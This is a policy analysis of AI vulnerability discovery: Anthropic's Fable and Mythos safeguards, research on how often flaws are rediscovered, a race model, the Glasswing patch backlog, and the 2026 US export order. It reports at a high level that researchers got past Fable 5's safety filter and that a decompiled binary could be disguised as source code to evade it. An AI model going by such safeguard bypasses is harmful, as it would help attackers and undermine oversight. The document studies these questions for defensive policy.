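A filter on one model also can't control how people use its answers. Someone could have Fable 5.1 find a flaw in source code and then ask a different model to write the exploit. Almost any model could do this for an easy flaw, but only a few can build an exploit for a browser with all its protections, so Anthropic's separation is most useful for protecting hardened targets.

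The filter still blocks some ordinary defensive coding tasks, such as writing patches. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, and the model blocks these tasks less often than Fable 5 but more often than Opus 5.

#### Who loses when binaries are off limits

Anthropic treats source code and binaries differently because it thinks people who search source code are mostly defenders, while people who search binaries are more often attackers. This makes sense for closed-source software, because the company that wrote it has the source code and can use Fable 5.1, while an attacker usually has only the compiled program. The rule also blocks comparing old and patched binaries, a method that Wijayadi and colleagues tested and that an attacker would use to study an update to closed-source software.

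The rule offers much less protection for open-source software, because attackers can download the source too. All 100 binaries in CyberBinGym came from open-source projects, so anyone looking for flaws in them could have given Fable 5.1 the source code instead. The volunteer who maintains the photo viewer and a thief who wants to exploit it both gain a strong tool for finding its flaws.

People defending software they didn't write lose the most. A hospital can't ask Fable 5.1 to check its scanner's closed software for vulnerabilities. Nor can an independent researcher who looks for flaws in commercial products, or a factory running a program whose maker has gone out of business. Wijayadi and colleagues list assessing other companies' binaries among the defensive uses of this ability. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for such work and directs them to its programme for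 verified users.

The line is also hard to draw precisely. A decompiler turns a binary back into rough source code, and language models can make the result easier to read by restoring sensible names and adding comments. A researcher might do this to study an abandoned program for which no other source exists, and an attacker might do it to disguise a binary as source code that the filter should allow.

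## Do defenders or attackers gain more when discovery becomes cheap?

Easier discovery helps defenders more than attackers if defenders can fix flaws about as fast as they find them, or if attackers remain slow to find flaws themselves. In 2026, large companies such as Mozilla fixed hundreds of AI-found flaws in their own products, but open-source maintainers fell far behind on fixes. Attackers have rarely used the flaws that Anthropic's models found, although they have started using AI themselves.

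### The case against looking for flaws

Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether finding flaws makes software safer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla pointed out that publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, while many machines stay unpatched for months. If the finder keeps quiet, the flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it independently.

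Rescorla compared the cost of the two choices. Let C_pub be the cost of attacks once everyone knows about the flaw, and C_priv the extra cost of attacks while only some attackers know. Disclosing the flaw costs C_pub for certain. Keeping quiet costs C_priv + C_pub, but only if an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability p. Disclosure therefore pays only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

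Suppose attacks on the photo viewer would cost its users $100,000 after publication, and secret attacks beforehand would cost another $20,000. Disclosing the flaw would then reduce their expected losses only if the chance of rediscovery were above 83%.

The chance that two people searching the same code will find the same flaw depends on how many flaws it contains. If there are only a few, they will often find the same one, and each fix noticeably reduces the number left. If the number is practically endless, they will almost never find the same one, and fixing one makes little difference.

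Rescorla examined 1,391 flaws from a public database, grouped by the year they first appeared in released software, to see whether the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. If it was, the rate of discovery should have fallen as each group aged. The rate clearly fell only for flaws from 1999. On the most favourable reading of the data, people found half of the remaining flaws about every two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no decline in the rate of discovery.

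Even if attackers were certain to rediscover a flaw, disclosing it might not be worthwhile, because most people would rather suffer an attack later than now. Discounting future harm by 3% a year, Rescorla calculated that discovery by an attacker had to cause at least 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher before disclosure was worthwhile. He thought this unlikely, and suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to installing patches faster and recovering from attacks.

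Rescorla's argument applies only to the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw, and he allowed that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. He also accepted that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. AI models that compare old and new versions of software have made it harder to do so.

Critics mostly attacked the assumption that rediscovery is rare. In an email discussion of the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon said experience suggested the opposite, because the bugs one person finds are often ones that others are likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and understudied.

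### How often two people find the same flaw

Ozment tried to answer that question a year later in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Between 2002 and 2004, Microsoft's security bulletins credited outsiders with reporting 182 flaws. At least 14 of them (7.7%) had two or more independent finders. This is probably an undercount, because it includes only people who reported a flaw before Microsoft released the patch.

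Ozment also examined cleaner data on the operating system OpenBSD. Two statistical models fitted the data, and both suggested that people were using up the stock of flaws. A larger follow-up study also found a decline, though it began later and was slower.

Two studies produced very different estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, used records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that 12.7% had been reported more than once.

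| Study | Flaws | Share that someone else found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft products | 7.7% before the patch |
| Ablon and Bogart | Flaws that a private group kept for exploits | 0.9% within 90 days, 5.7% within a year, 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 9.5% within three months, 10.8% in all |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 20.2% within three months, 21.9% in all |

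Herr and colleagues first published higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, but lowered both by about three percentage points after finding that some duplicates were flaws reported twice by the same person or by Google's automatic testing system. They still disagreed with RAND's figure of less than 1% in 90 days.

The two studies looked at different people. People who report flaws in Chrome often use similar tools on the same code. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build secret exploits look for different flaws and use different methods. Neither study could count how often attackers secretly rediscover flaws, the kind of rediscovery that would do the most harm. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this point about RAND's study, which measured how often flaws became public.

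AI probably pushes the rediscovery rate towards the higher estimates. Ozment listed the use of similar tools as one reason people find the same flaws, and thousands of people now search with the same few models. There is already some evidence of overlap. A fifth of XBOW's reports on HackerOne were duplicates, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

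### A government rule built on rediscovery

Governments face Rescorla's choice when their intelligence agencies find a flaw they would like to use. In the United States, government departments decide such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, weighing the value of using a flaw against the risk of leaving it unfixed. The process applies to newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, according to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default, unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

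Inside Privacy reported that the White House published this charter after critics alleged that attackers had exploited flaws the government was withholding. The National Security Agency (NSA), which has used such flaws itself, runs the secretariat.

If RAND's estimate is right, a secret flaw will probably stay secret for years. The exploits in its data lasted 6.9 years on average, so disclosing any one of them would have protected few people from an attacker who had found the same flaw. Secrecy is riskier if the estimate by Herr and colleagues is closer to the truth. Flaws can also leak without anyone rediscovering them. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and one of the leaked flaws made the WannaCry attack possible.

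When flaws become easier to find, an agency has more reason to disclose the ones it knows about. If attackers have a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw in a year, searching ten times faster raises that chance to about 65%. The agency also gives up less by disclosing a flaw if it can easily find another.

### A model of the race

A simple model with made-up rates illustrates when faster discovery helps defenders. Suppose attackers find the photo viewer's missing length check at a rate of *a* per year and defenders find it at a rate of *d* per year. Once defenders find it, a fix takes *T* years.

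Attackers can get the flaw before the fix in two ways. They may find it first, with probability a/(a + d). Otherwise the defenders find it first, and the attackers then have a chance of 1 − e^(−aT) of rediscovering it while the maintainer works on the fix. The total chance is

a/(a + d) + [d/(a + d)] × (1 − e^(−aT))

Suppose attackers find a given flaw at a rate of a = 0.1 per year, defenders find it at a rate of d = 0.4 per year, and a fix takes T = 0.25 years, or three months. Attackers then have a 9.5% chance of finding the flaw in a given year if nobody fixes it, which falls between RAND's estimate and the estimate for Chrome. They find it before defenders 20% of the time, and another 2% of the time they find it after defenders do but before the fix, for a total of 22%.

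| What changes | Chance that attackers have the flaw before the fix | How long they have it, on average, if they get it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 2.5 years |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 38% | 4 months |
| Both sides search and defenders fix ten times faster | 22% | 3 months |
| Only defenders search ten times faster | 5% | 4 months |
| Only attackers search ten times faster | 78% | 2.5 years |

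When both sides speed up equally, attackers still have a 20% chance of finding the flaw first. The extra risk comes entirely from the three months of repair, when attackers who search ten times faster are much more likely to rediscover the flaw. If both sides searched a hundred times faster and repair still took three months, attackers would have a 93% chance of finding the flaw before it was fixed.

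In the last column, where both sides search faster, attackers get more flaws but lose them much sooner, because defenders also find the flaws that attackers already have. Whether attackers benefit depends on what they want. A spy who hopes to read someone's messages for years is worse off, but a criminal who can break into thousands of machines in a weekend is better off, since four months is more than enough time.

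Repair time is also fixed in the model, but a flood of reports can lengthen it. If both sides search ten times faster and fixes start taking a year, the chance rises to 71%. Delays matter less if only defenders search faster. In that case, defenders remain better off than at the start unless fixes take more than about 2.2 years.

#### What the model leaves out

The model ends with the fix, but attackers can use a patch to build exploits for systems that haven't installed it, and some systems never receive updates. Rescorla's C_pub covers the harm from these attacks. AI has probably increased this harm, while automatic updates reduce it. A defender's discovery can therefore lead to attacks even if no attacker would have found the flaw independently.

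Some flaws are easy to find, and many people find them at about the same time. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. The model also leaves out this clustering, because it treats every flaw as equally hard to find and each side's discoveries as independent of the other's. The first weeks of a repair are therefore riskier than the model suggests, and defenders would gain most by speeding up the early part of the process.

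In other ways the model is too pessimistic. It counts every flaw that attackers find, including those they can't exploit. It also omits protections such as sandboxes, which can limit the damage when an exploit works. And it follows a single flaw, so it leaves out the new flaws that programmers add as they write more code.

### Discovery has outpaced repair in open-source software

Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and maintainers access to Mythos Preview, is the largest test so far of what defenders can do when vulnerabilities are easy to find. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic said the project had uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical.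 Anthropic based its figures on a survey of only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

The total includes every verified flaw, fixed or not. The most detailed public evidence on repairs is Anthropic's ledger of flaws it has found in other people's software and reported to maintainers.

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | About 530, all rated high or critical | 75 |
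| June | 1,596 | 97 |
| September | About 2,550 | 202 |

The May figures come from Aspen Digital (2026), the June figures from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the September figures from Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. The low number of fixes in May was understandable because Anthropic had announced the project only six weeks earlier and gives maintainers 90 days. By September, the 90 days had passed for the reports in the first two rows, but only about 8% of all reported flaws had a recorded fix.

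The true share fixed may be higher, because Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, more than twice as many as its ledger. Garrity could not reconcile the two. After the first results, Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to understand why.

Some reports also turned out to be wrong or less serious than they first looked. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 reports, more than had a recorded fix. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. A maintainer may be right to leave a minor flaw for later, so the backlog overstates the danger to users.

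Still, the backlog is large. The ledger gained about 100 fixes between June and September. At that rate, maintainers would need about five years to deal with the 2,096 reports still open, and the average report would wait about two and a half years. In the model, defenders lose the benefit of a tenfold advantage in search when the wait reaches 2.2 years. If the dashboard's figure of 421 is correct, the average wait is closer to ten months, and defenders keep most of the benefit. These are rough estimates, since the pace could change and some reports will need no fix.

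By September, Anthropic's models had found 26,153 possible vulnerabilities, but Anthropic had reported only about a tenth of them to maintainers. It described human checking as the slowest step. According to Aspen Digital, several maintainers had also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they lacked time to design fixes. Anthropic called the imbalance between finding and fixing vulnerabilities "a major challenge for cybersecurity" in a statement that Help Net Security quoted.

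A slower pace would protect volunteers from overload, but it would leave known flaws unfixed while others search for them. AI can write candidate patches, but these can introduce new security risks, according to research by 1Password and Veracode cited in The Hacker News.

#### Companies that own the code did better

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, Techzine reported. Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code, and it can send updates straight to users. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

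Microsoft said its patches would keep getting larger for some time. Oracle moved to monthly updates for critical security problems, according to The Hacker News, and Anthropic urged other developers to shorten their patch cycles too.

A faster release helps only if customers install it. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw in CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack rose from 32 to 43 days. It also cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker that shows an average of less than one day between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack. Organisations need time to test updates, and testing gets harder as the number of patches grows. So even if a company fixes its own code quickly, its customers may remain exposed for weeks.

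### What attackers have done so far

Garrity examined 300 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Project Glasswing and found evidence of attacks on only 2 (0.67%). At least 180 of the 300 were rated high or critical, so the low figure isn't simply because the flaws were trivial.

Both exploited flaws were in web software. One, in the publishing system Ghost, let an attacker insert commands into a database query. The other, in a file-sharing server from Rejetto, let an attacker forge a logged-in session. Flaws like these are usually easier to exploit than memory errors, so we can infer little about them from a low rate of attacks on memory errors.

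The figure of 2 in 300 is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the project prevented attacks, because many of the flaws had been public for only a few months and some attacks go unnoticed. The 300 are also only flaws that defenders found and published, so the figure doesn't measure how many flaws attackers have found with AI and kept to themselves, which determines a in the model.

Google's research suggests that AI is finding serious flaws as well as minor ones. In September, the company published an analysis showing that AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine over a network, as Kovacs (2026) reported for SecurityWeek. Defenders therefore gain more by finding these flaws first, and failing to do so causes more harm. This finding and Garrity's evidence that Claude exaggerates severity can both be true, despite the tension between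 them, because a flaw may allow remote control in principle but affect little software that people use.

There is direct evidence that criminals use AI too. In May, Google found a criminal group preparing a large-scale attack with a zero-day exploit, and stopped it. According to CyberScoop, Google was fairly confident that the group had used AI throughout the process, but had not established whether AI had also found the flaw. One clue that the group had used AI was a made-up severity score in the code, of the kind that language models invent.

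By November, the evidence of AI-assisted attacks was stronger. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reported that state-backed groups and criminals were using teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage break-ins. One such system had turned flaws into working attacks on its own. This is clearer evidence of faster exploitation than of faster discovery. Faster exploitation is most worrying for organisations that patch slowly.

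A rise in the number of zero-days attackers use would be better evidence of faster discovery. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so there was no clear upward trend before the strongest models appeared. A 2026 count well above 100 would suggest that attackers had sped up too, although better detection could also raise the count.

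### A finite stock or a growing queue

On one reading of this evidence, defenders will eventually win because software contains a finite number of flaws. Each fix removes one for good, and checking new code before release, as Google already does every day for Chrome, stops others from reaching users. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security products, expects code to be harder to exploit than ever once AI is part of ordinary development.

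The OpenBSD research supports this view, but recent results suggest that the stock of vulnerabilities is larger than it seemed. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had found a few months earlier. The earlier search had exhausted only the flaws that Opus 4.6 could detect, so each stronger model may find more. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, with AI's help. Veracode found that roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk.

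The other reading is that discovery will outpace repair for long enough to do serious harm. deSouza also warns of this, calling the transition "a critical window of risk". In the model, if search and repair stayed at their original speeds, attackers would within a year find about 9 of the 100 initial flaws before they were fixed. If both sides searched ten times faster but repair still took three months, attackers would find about 37.

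Defenders' head start is short compared with the time it takes to clear the backlog of unfixed flaws. According to Aspen Digital, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the leading models. Attackers using a free model may therefore be able to find a flaw that Anthropic reported in May and that was still unfixed in September.

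Both readings can be right about different software. Firefox and Chrome have the staff to fix their existing flaws and automatic updates to deliver the fixes, so their users will probably be safer within a few years. Discovery increases just as much for a small library with one volunteer or a hospital device that nobody updates, but the flaws don't get repaired. More maintainers and faster updates would help that software more than another thousand vulnerability reports.

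Slowing discovery would reduce the risk only if it slowed attackers too. In the model, returning both sides to their original speeds lowers the risk from 38% to 22%. If a restriction slowed only defenders, while attackers kept searching at ten times the original speed with AI models that nobody controls, the risk would rise to 78%.

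## What happened when governments restricted tools that find or exploit vulnerabilities?

Government restrictions on tools that find or exploit vulnerabilities have also hindered defensive work, and governments have later narrowed or lifted them. This happened with export controls on hacking software that the United States and its partners agreed to in 2013, and with a US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026. There is much less evidence about how many flaws stayed unfixed as a result, or whether either restriction slowed attackers.

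### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added controls aimed at companies that sold spying tools to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then takes data, changes data or makes a program run someone else's instructions. The controls covered products for creating, delivering or commanding such software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

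The controls therefore covered exploitation, but they still affected people who wanted flaws fixed. A picture that only crashed the photo viewer would have fallen outside the definition. But the American who found the flaw might have worked out how to get past the viewer's guard values and take control, and wanted to explain this to a maintainer in Germany who doubted that the flaw was serious. Sending that explanation could have required an export licence, because it contained knowledge for developing intrusion software.

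The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015 that would have put the controls into American law. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused one for products with zero-day exploits. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in an American office also counts as an export. Published information needs no licence, so someone who found a vulnerability could have posted an exploit publicly, where attackers could see it, but might have had to wait for a licence to warn the maintainer privately.

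Google objected that it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences to continue ordinary security research. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounties, joined the US expert group that renegotiated the controls. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, an essay for Luta Security, the company she founded, she recalls that the 2013 wording covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders".

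The Commerce Department never put the 2015 draft into effect. Wassenaar's members agreed on exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response in December 2017, four years after they adopted the controls. The United States did not apply its own version of the controls until 2022.

The American draft never took effect, so most of the harm researchers described was only predicted. But Japan had already adopted the controls, and in 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew as a sponsor of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. Contestants there demonstrated exploits so that phone makers could fix the flaws.

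### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which had filters against security misuse, while a small number of Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer filters. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

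Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an order to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could apply to the Commerce Department for a licence to restore their access. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

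#### The government's reasons

In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. But Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026).

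The two accounts are compatible, because the fear Reuters described closely matches the legal test Lutnick had to meet. HEAL Security reports that he relied partly on a regulation that lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching a "military-intelligence end user". Lutnick seems to have named the danger the regulation covers without explaining why these models posed it.

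A report from Amazon appears to have prompted the order. Amazon's researchers had found the bypass mentioned earlier, which revealed several vulnerabilities and led to one exploit demonstration. Officials reportedly concluded that if researchers in the United States could do this, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

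The Hacker News cited two other explanations. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass and had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Semafor reported fears that a group linked to China had gained access, but it was unclear which group or how. If Semafor was right, officials may have been reacting to an actual leak, and the Amazon report would explain less of their decision.

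#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same flaws. The order covered neither of those two models, so anyone could still use them to find the flaws.

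This is a good argument that the reported flaws did not justify the order, but it doesn't show how much the bypass could have revealed. According to Moussouris, who had read the research paper, the researchers used code with published flaws and code with flaws planted for the test. Such code is suitable for checking whether a safeguard works, but not for measuring the most a model can do once the safeguard fails. Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. It also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the company changed them.

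Moussouris argued that there was nothing to fix, because the behaviour in the paper was ordinary code repair. Defenders find bugs, repair them and test the repairs every day, and she called help with this "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". In her view, a developer could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software. Her argument is stronger for finding and repairing flaws than for the one exploit demonstration, although testing a patch often requires an input that triggers the flaw.

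Other critics objected to how the government had acted. Export control experts told Reuters that the order was the first use of a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They questioned whether the power applied, because customers generally use AI models remotely and the export regulations don't control remote access. Members of Congress described the order as a significant new use of export controls with consequences for the whole industry in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might need export restrictions, but wanted clear and consistent rules. He also questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had played a part. Earlier in the year, the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused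 to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### What the suspension cost defenders

Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said many companies were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test defensive methods. She thought the suspension would shorten the time they had to prepare before attackers made full use of similar models.

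Gloster also pointed out that security companies hire worldwide. Even if Anthropic could have checked nationality, a team with one American, one Indian and one German researcher would have had to split its work according to who could use the model. The 2015 draft would have caused the same problem.

The US government's own defenders lost access too. Defense One (2026) described a post in which *The Economist*, citing an official, reported that the National Security Agency's red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, could no longer use Mythos. They had been authorised to use it through Project Glasswing. The loss of access also stunted allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

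Security executives and experts from companies including Adobe, Google and Nvidia asked the government to lift the order. Reuters counted more than 80 signatures on their letter, and Bloomberg Government more than 100. The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", but also that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's lead was small, but then defenders could have switched to another model without losing much. Anthropic's evidence about weaker models likewise weakens both the case for the order and the claim that the order did great damage.

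Losing Fable 5 probably mattered little to people looking for flaws, because it had been available for only three days and its filters already blocked vulnerability discovery. The partners using Mythos 5 lost more, though the first of them regained access after two weeks. In the model of the race between attackers and defenders, attackers who search at the faster rate have about a 4% chance of finding a particular flaw in two weeks. A two-week delay would therefore have let attackers find only a few of the flaws that Mythos 5 would otherwise have helped to fix. A longer suspension would have done more harm, and nobody knew in advance how long this one would last.

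Nobody has published a count of vulnerability searches that stopped or patches that were late. Testimony from security teams shows that the order disrupted their work, but not how much less secure software became.

### How the controls ended

Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of named US organisations on June 26. In a letter reported by Bloomberg and carried by Fortune (2026), he wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that the model could go to certain trusted partners. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. Lutnick then wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. According to Reuters' source, the government had also approved Fable 5 before its release.

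In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier for Fable 5's filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish how many more.

Moussouris had predicted that fixing the bypass would make the model less useful for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that it had, because defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging. She added that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos and so would have to make do with the filtered version. She also expected other American developers to tighten their filters to avoid similar orders.

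There is no direct evidence that government restrictions hindered defenders, but safeguards that AI developers built themselves did hinder one company in an emergency. In July, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, whose staff tried to investigate using leading commercial models. According to Aspen Digital, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so Hugging Face ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Nothing connects those safeguards to the June order, but the case shows that a filter can block defenders when they have the least time to find an alternative.

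Fable 5's most important restriction on vulnerability discovery remained for about two months after the export controls ended, until Fable 5.1 lifted it for source code in September.

### Was this a discovery trigger?

The June order looks at first like a hazard trigger based on discovery. The government learned that a public model could identify vulnerabilities, and within days the model was no longer available. Most of the worrying output consisted of flaws the model had found, and only one exploit was demonstrated.

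But the government had known for months that Anthropic's models could find vulnerabilities, and it had not objected when Mythos 5 went to selected partners with fewer safeguards. It acted when a safeguard failed on Fable 5, the version anyone could use. Lutnick then allowed Mythos 5 back before Fable 5. If the ability alone had been the problem, the less restricted model should have come back last. This order suggests that officials cared about who could use the ability and whether the safeguards would stop everyone else from using it.

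CyberScoop noted that the order left out Daybreak, an OpenAI offering with similar abilities to find and patch flaws. A rule based on discovery would have covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. The government was not concerned with Anthropic alone, since OpenAI reportedly negotiated a controlled release of GPT-5.6 later in June while CAISI tested it. But the government did not impose export controls on OpenAI.

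The case is therefore weak evidence about how a carefully written discovery threshold would work. Nobody had set a level of ability in advance or had to compare the model with others before acting. It is better evidence about what happens when a restriction's terms don't fit the way people use a product. The government restricted access by nationality, but Anthropic could not check nationality, so American hospitals and software companies lost access to the models, as did any foreign spies. A written discovery trigger could fail in the same way if it called for a restriction that developers could not apply precisely.

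Pressure over a failed safeguard can also restrict vulnerability discovery. In this case, the quickest way for Anthropic to satisfy the government was to block more of the behaviour described in the report, and that behaviour was close to everyday code repair.

Officials corrected this restriction in 18 days, compared with four years for the Wassenaar controls. A single company and a single department could settle the matter, whereas changing Wassenaar's wording required all its members to agree. A mistake in an international agreement or a statute would probably take longer to undo than one in an executive order or a company's policy.

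### Promoting and restricting discovery in the same month

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that treated AI vulnerability discovery as something to expand. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells several agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to keep groups from unknowingly duplicating each other's scans, confirm the vulnerabilities they find, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches.

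Other provisions direct agencies to look for grant money for "advanced AI vulnerability detection" and, where appropriate, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to the strongest models. These organizations are among the defenders least able to find and fix flaws on their own.

The executive order also contains a hazard trigger. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose which partners get early access. This trigger leads to testing and a head start for defenders, which hinders defensive work far less than a suspension does. Because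 the tests are classified, outsiders can't tell whether finding vulnerabilities alone would meet the threshold.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licensing system. But that statement applies only to that section, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, so Lutnick could still impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later under the 2018 act. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would volunteer its next model for testing if officials might use the results against it.

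On June 22, while the controls were still in force, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes called on business leaders to use AI for defence. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the agencies' leaders wrote that AI tools could help organisations detect vulnerabilities earlier, that adversaries were already using AI to move faster, and that "defenders must do the same". Citizens of the other four countries could not use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 at the time because of an American order, and Americans could not use them either.

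However, organisations could follow all of the statement's advice without those two models, using other models or none. Most of the advice concerned installing patches faster, replacing unsupported systems and limiting access to important ones. The statement also warned that success would not come from having the most tools.

The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14. It reportedly uses VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating vulnerability reports. Aspen Digital welcomed the project but found no public details on how it would check and prioritise patches or help organisations that lack the staff to install them. AI-found flaws had been piling up at those stages. Aspen Digital concluded in its paper that the US response had prioritised restricting models over helping critical infrastructure.

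### The NSA and AI cryptography research

By December, the government was trying to slow a different kind of discovery, that of weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography. Cryptography protects messages, payments and passwords with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. A weakness in the mathematics can affect every product that relies on it, even a product with no mistakes in its code.

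According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

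The New York Times reported the request on December 3. According to the Times, as summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had paused, but Reuters' sources were more definite. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays their account that Anthropic had been on hold since October, Google had almost stopped in November, and OpenAI had also paused.

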